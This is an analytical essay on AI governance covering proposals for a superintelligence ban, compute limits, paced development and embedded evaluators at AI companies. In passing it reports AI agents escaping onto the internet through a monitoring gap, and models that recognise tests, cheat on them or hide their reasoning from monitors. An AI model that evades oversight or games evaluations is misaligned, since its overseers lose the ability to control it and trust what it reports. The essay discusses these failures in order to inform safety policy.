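Even Yampolskiy does not put the chance of controlling AI at zero. Hunt's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, in Scientific American, reports Yampolskiy's guess that safety research might raise the chance from 1 per cent to perhaps 2. Hunt wants a global pause, arguing that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its safeguards, however small. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety work, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough".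 Leike is right about the standard, but a 2 per cent chance of control would not meet it. The case for a ban is therefore strongest when it relies on the poor odds of control rather than on the theorems.

### What a ban would cost, and who could enforce it

A ban would delay whatever good a superintelligence might do. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

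A ban would sacrifice a lot, but the risk is also large on the estimates its supporters accept. MIRI quotes Hinton as once suggesting a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years. Counting only people alive today, that is about 800 million expected deaths, roughly as many as the world has from all causes in 13 years. So even if a superintelligence would end death at once, waiting up to 13 years would save lives on average, provided the wait removed the risk. With a risk of 1 per cent, the same calculation justifies waiting little more than a year. People who disagree about how much a ban would sacrifice therefore disagree mostly about the size of the risk.

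Enforcement is a harder problem. ControlAI defines superintelligent AI as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Governments could not wait to act until a system met that definition, so a ban has to cover something that comes earlier and that inspectors can measure.

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty that would restrict the computing power used to train AI. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, so a smaller, unmonitored group would be of little use for exceeding it. Inspection is also easier because only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

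But computing power is only a proxy for danger, so Goodhart's law applies to the ban too. Developers who could not use more computing power would look for ways to do more with what they had. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computing power. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some AI research, which is much harder to inspect than a data center.

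In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. The first reason counts against a ban that binds only some countries, but it counts less against a brief pause, because Amodei also argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

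### Buying time

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz makes the case for starting early, arguing that companies and governments that have not prepared will be unable to coordinate in time, or will have to do it by much worse means.

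Companies want a government's help because slowing down alone is costly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here companies A and B score each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

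| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A scores one point more by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. If A thought that racing would probably end in catastrophe, it might value winning the race at less than 3. It would then slow down as long as it could check that B had done so too. Reliable ways to check a rival's training would therefore be useful even without penalties.

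In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and a way to pace the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

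A wait of 60 to 90 days would hardly affect a company that needed a year to build each model. But if AI cut that time to 30 days, a 90-day wait would make each generation take four times as long. However fast AI does the work, the wait allows at most four to six large steps a year, so it mainly slows runaway improvement.

The rule also depends on what counts as "much stronger". If regulators compared each model only with the one before, a company could avoid the wait by taking many small steps, each below the threshold. Regulators could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. They would still need a reliable measure of capability, which is harder to get when models cheat on tests.

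The proposal assumes that oversight can catch up if it has time. Two or three months is long enough to check a model carefully with existing methods, but probably not to invent much better ones. Amodei's forecast puts a reliable scan of a model's internals in 2030 at the earliest. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2027, delaying it until then would take about twelve 90-day waits. But slowing down would also keep existing methods useful for longer, since models' written reasoning tends to reveal less as their pretraining improves.

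Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection is fair, and supporters of a slower pace and supporters of a ban disagree most clearly about this premise. If control needs a discovery that nobody is close to making, careful work at a moderate speed will only postpone failure.

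### Who gains from a slower pace

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

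The criticism applies to some parts of the plan more than others. If meeting the testing rules cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, and a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Such rules favour large companies unless they apply only to the most capable models. Requiring developers to wait before using a much stronger model has the opposite effect, because it holds back whoever is ahead and lets rivals catch up.

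Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would be more likely to ask for protection from such state laws and from liability. This doesn't show that Anthropic's motives are pure, but a self-interested company can propose a good rule. Anthropic's self-interest is a better reason to keep it from setting the thresholds than to reject the rule.

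### Intelligence and power

A ban and a slower pace both focus on how capable AI becomes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think this is the wrong focus. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still transform the world, as electricity did.

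They distinguish intelligence from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more power than their ancestors did because they have better technology, not better brains. An AI system's power likewise depends on what people allow it to do and what they connect it to. For example, a program may forecast demand for electricity better than any engineer. If it only displays its forecasts, the engineers can ignore a bad one, but if the same program also controls the switches, a mistake could black out a city.

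This weakens both arguments about superintelligence without refuting their premises. A system with a badly flawed objective can damage only what it can affect. The engineers need to understand the switches and the grid, but not how the program makes its forecasts. The distinction also shows that ControlAI's definition assumes a disputed point. It defines superintelligent AI as more powerful than any nation, but people disagree about whether a highly intelligent system would gain that much power.

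In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) extend the view to more capable AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may make drug discovery much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics for assuming that superintelligence would remove such obstacles.

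They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on aligning every model or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They want many defences and call resilience the most neglected. A hospital with offline backups, for instance, can recover from an AI-run attack whoever is responsible for it. Resilience works well against harms that people can survive and repair, but it offers much less protection against the sudden and total defeat that MIRI fears.

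There are two good objections to relying on limits to a system's power. The first is that a capable system may take power that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they got onto the internet in July. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a failure of ordinary security, which people know how to improve. That is true of the July incident, but the limits have to hold against the system's own skill at getting around them, so a more intelligent system needs stronger limits.

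The other objection is that competition pushes people to hand over the power themselves. This has already happened in finance, where trading firms let software buy and sell without human approval because a firm that waited for it would miss the trade. In 2012 faulty software at one of them, Knight Capital, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Regulators can impose the same limits on every firm. After a sudden crash in 2010, US regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for shares whose prices moved too fast. The pauses did not save Knight, but they reduce the damage that one firm's software can do to the whole market.

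No regulator can impose such a limit on rival armies. Hunt fears that competition between great powers could lead to AI taking over almost all military strategy and fighting. Stronger institutions would therefore have to solve a version of the prisoner's dilemma that companies face when they try to slow down. Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions so that society gets AI's benefits sooner. Some of those reforms would remove delays that now limit how fast AI gains power, so reformers would need to distinguish pointless delays from useful checks.

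### Why evaluators moved inside the companies

Whichever proposal they prefer, governments need to know what is happening inside AI companies. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough:

- A model may do serious harm inside the company long before its release.
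- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.
- Models may recognise a test and behave differently.

A test of finished products would not have covered the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

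OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have published terms that can be set beside METR's first assessment at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much is AI speeding up AI research? | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls? | How well do OpenAI's tests catch deception and reward hacking? |
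| Time | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Staff | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Six people | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | Apollo may explain its conditions and limitations publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, and bars results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw written reasoning and selected tests and records. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

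In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This matters because employees can tell evaluators about things the evaluators did not ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme does not meet the September promise.

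### What the evaluators can and cannot detect

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what this access can achieve. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised if the pace were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

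Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Though not false, the public statement left out an uncertainty that readers would have wanted to know about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

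The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic. METR took no payment for the work, but a company that decides which evaluators get access can choose a more agreeable one next time.

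Evaluators are well placed to find failures of procedure. Anyone who had asked OpenAI in June which training and test runs it monitored could have found the gap that the July agents went through, without understanding the models. Rare misbehaviour is much harder to find. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, people who read 1,000 randomly chosen records have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. AI tools can search many more records, but they proved unreliable in the July investigation. Evaluators also depend on much the same evidence as the company's staff, so they too will see less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

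An evaluator can find a problem without having the power to fix it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to correct faults before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it means the public may hear of a danger only after the company has dealt with it. If Transluce finds that an internal-only model is dangerous, it cannot publish the result. It can give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would then have to decide whether to act. Under Amodei's proposed law, a government could also act.
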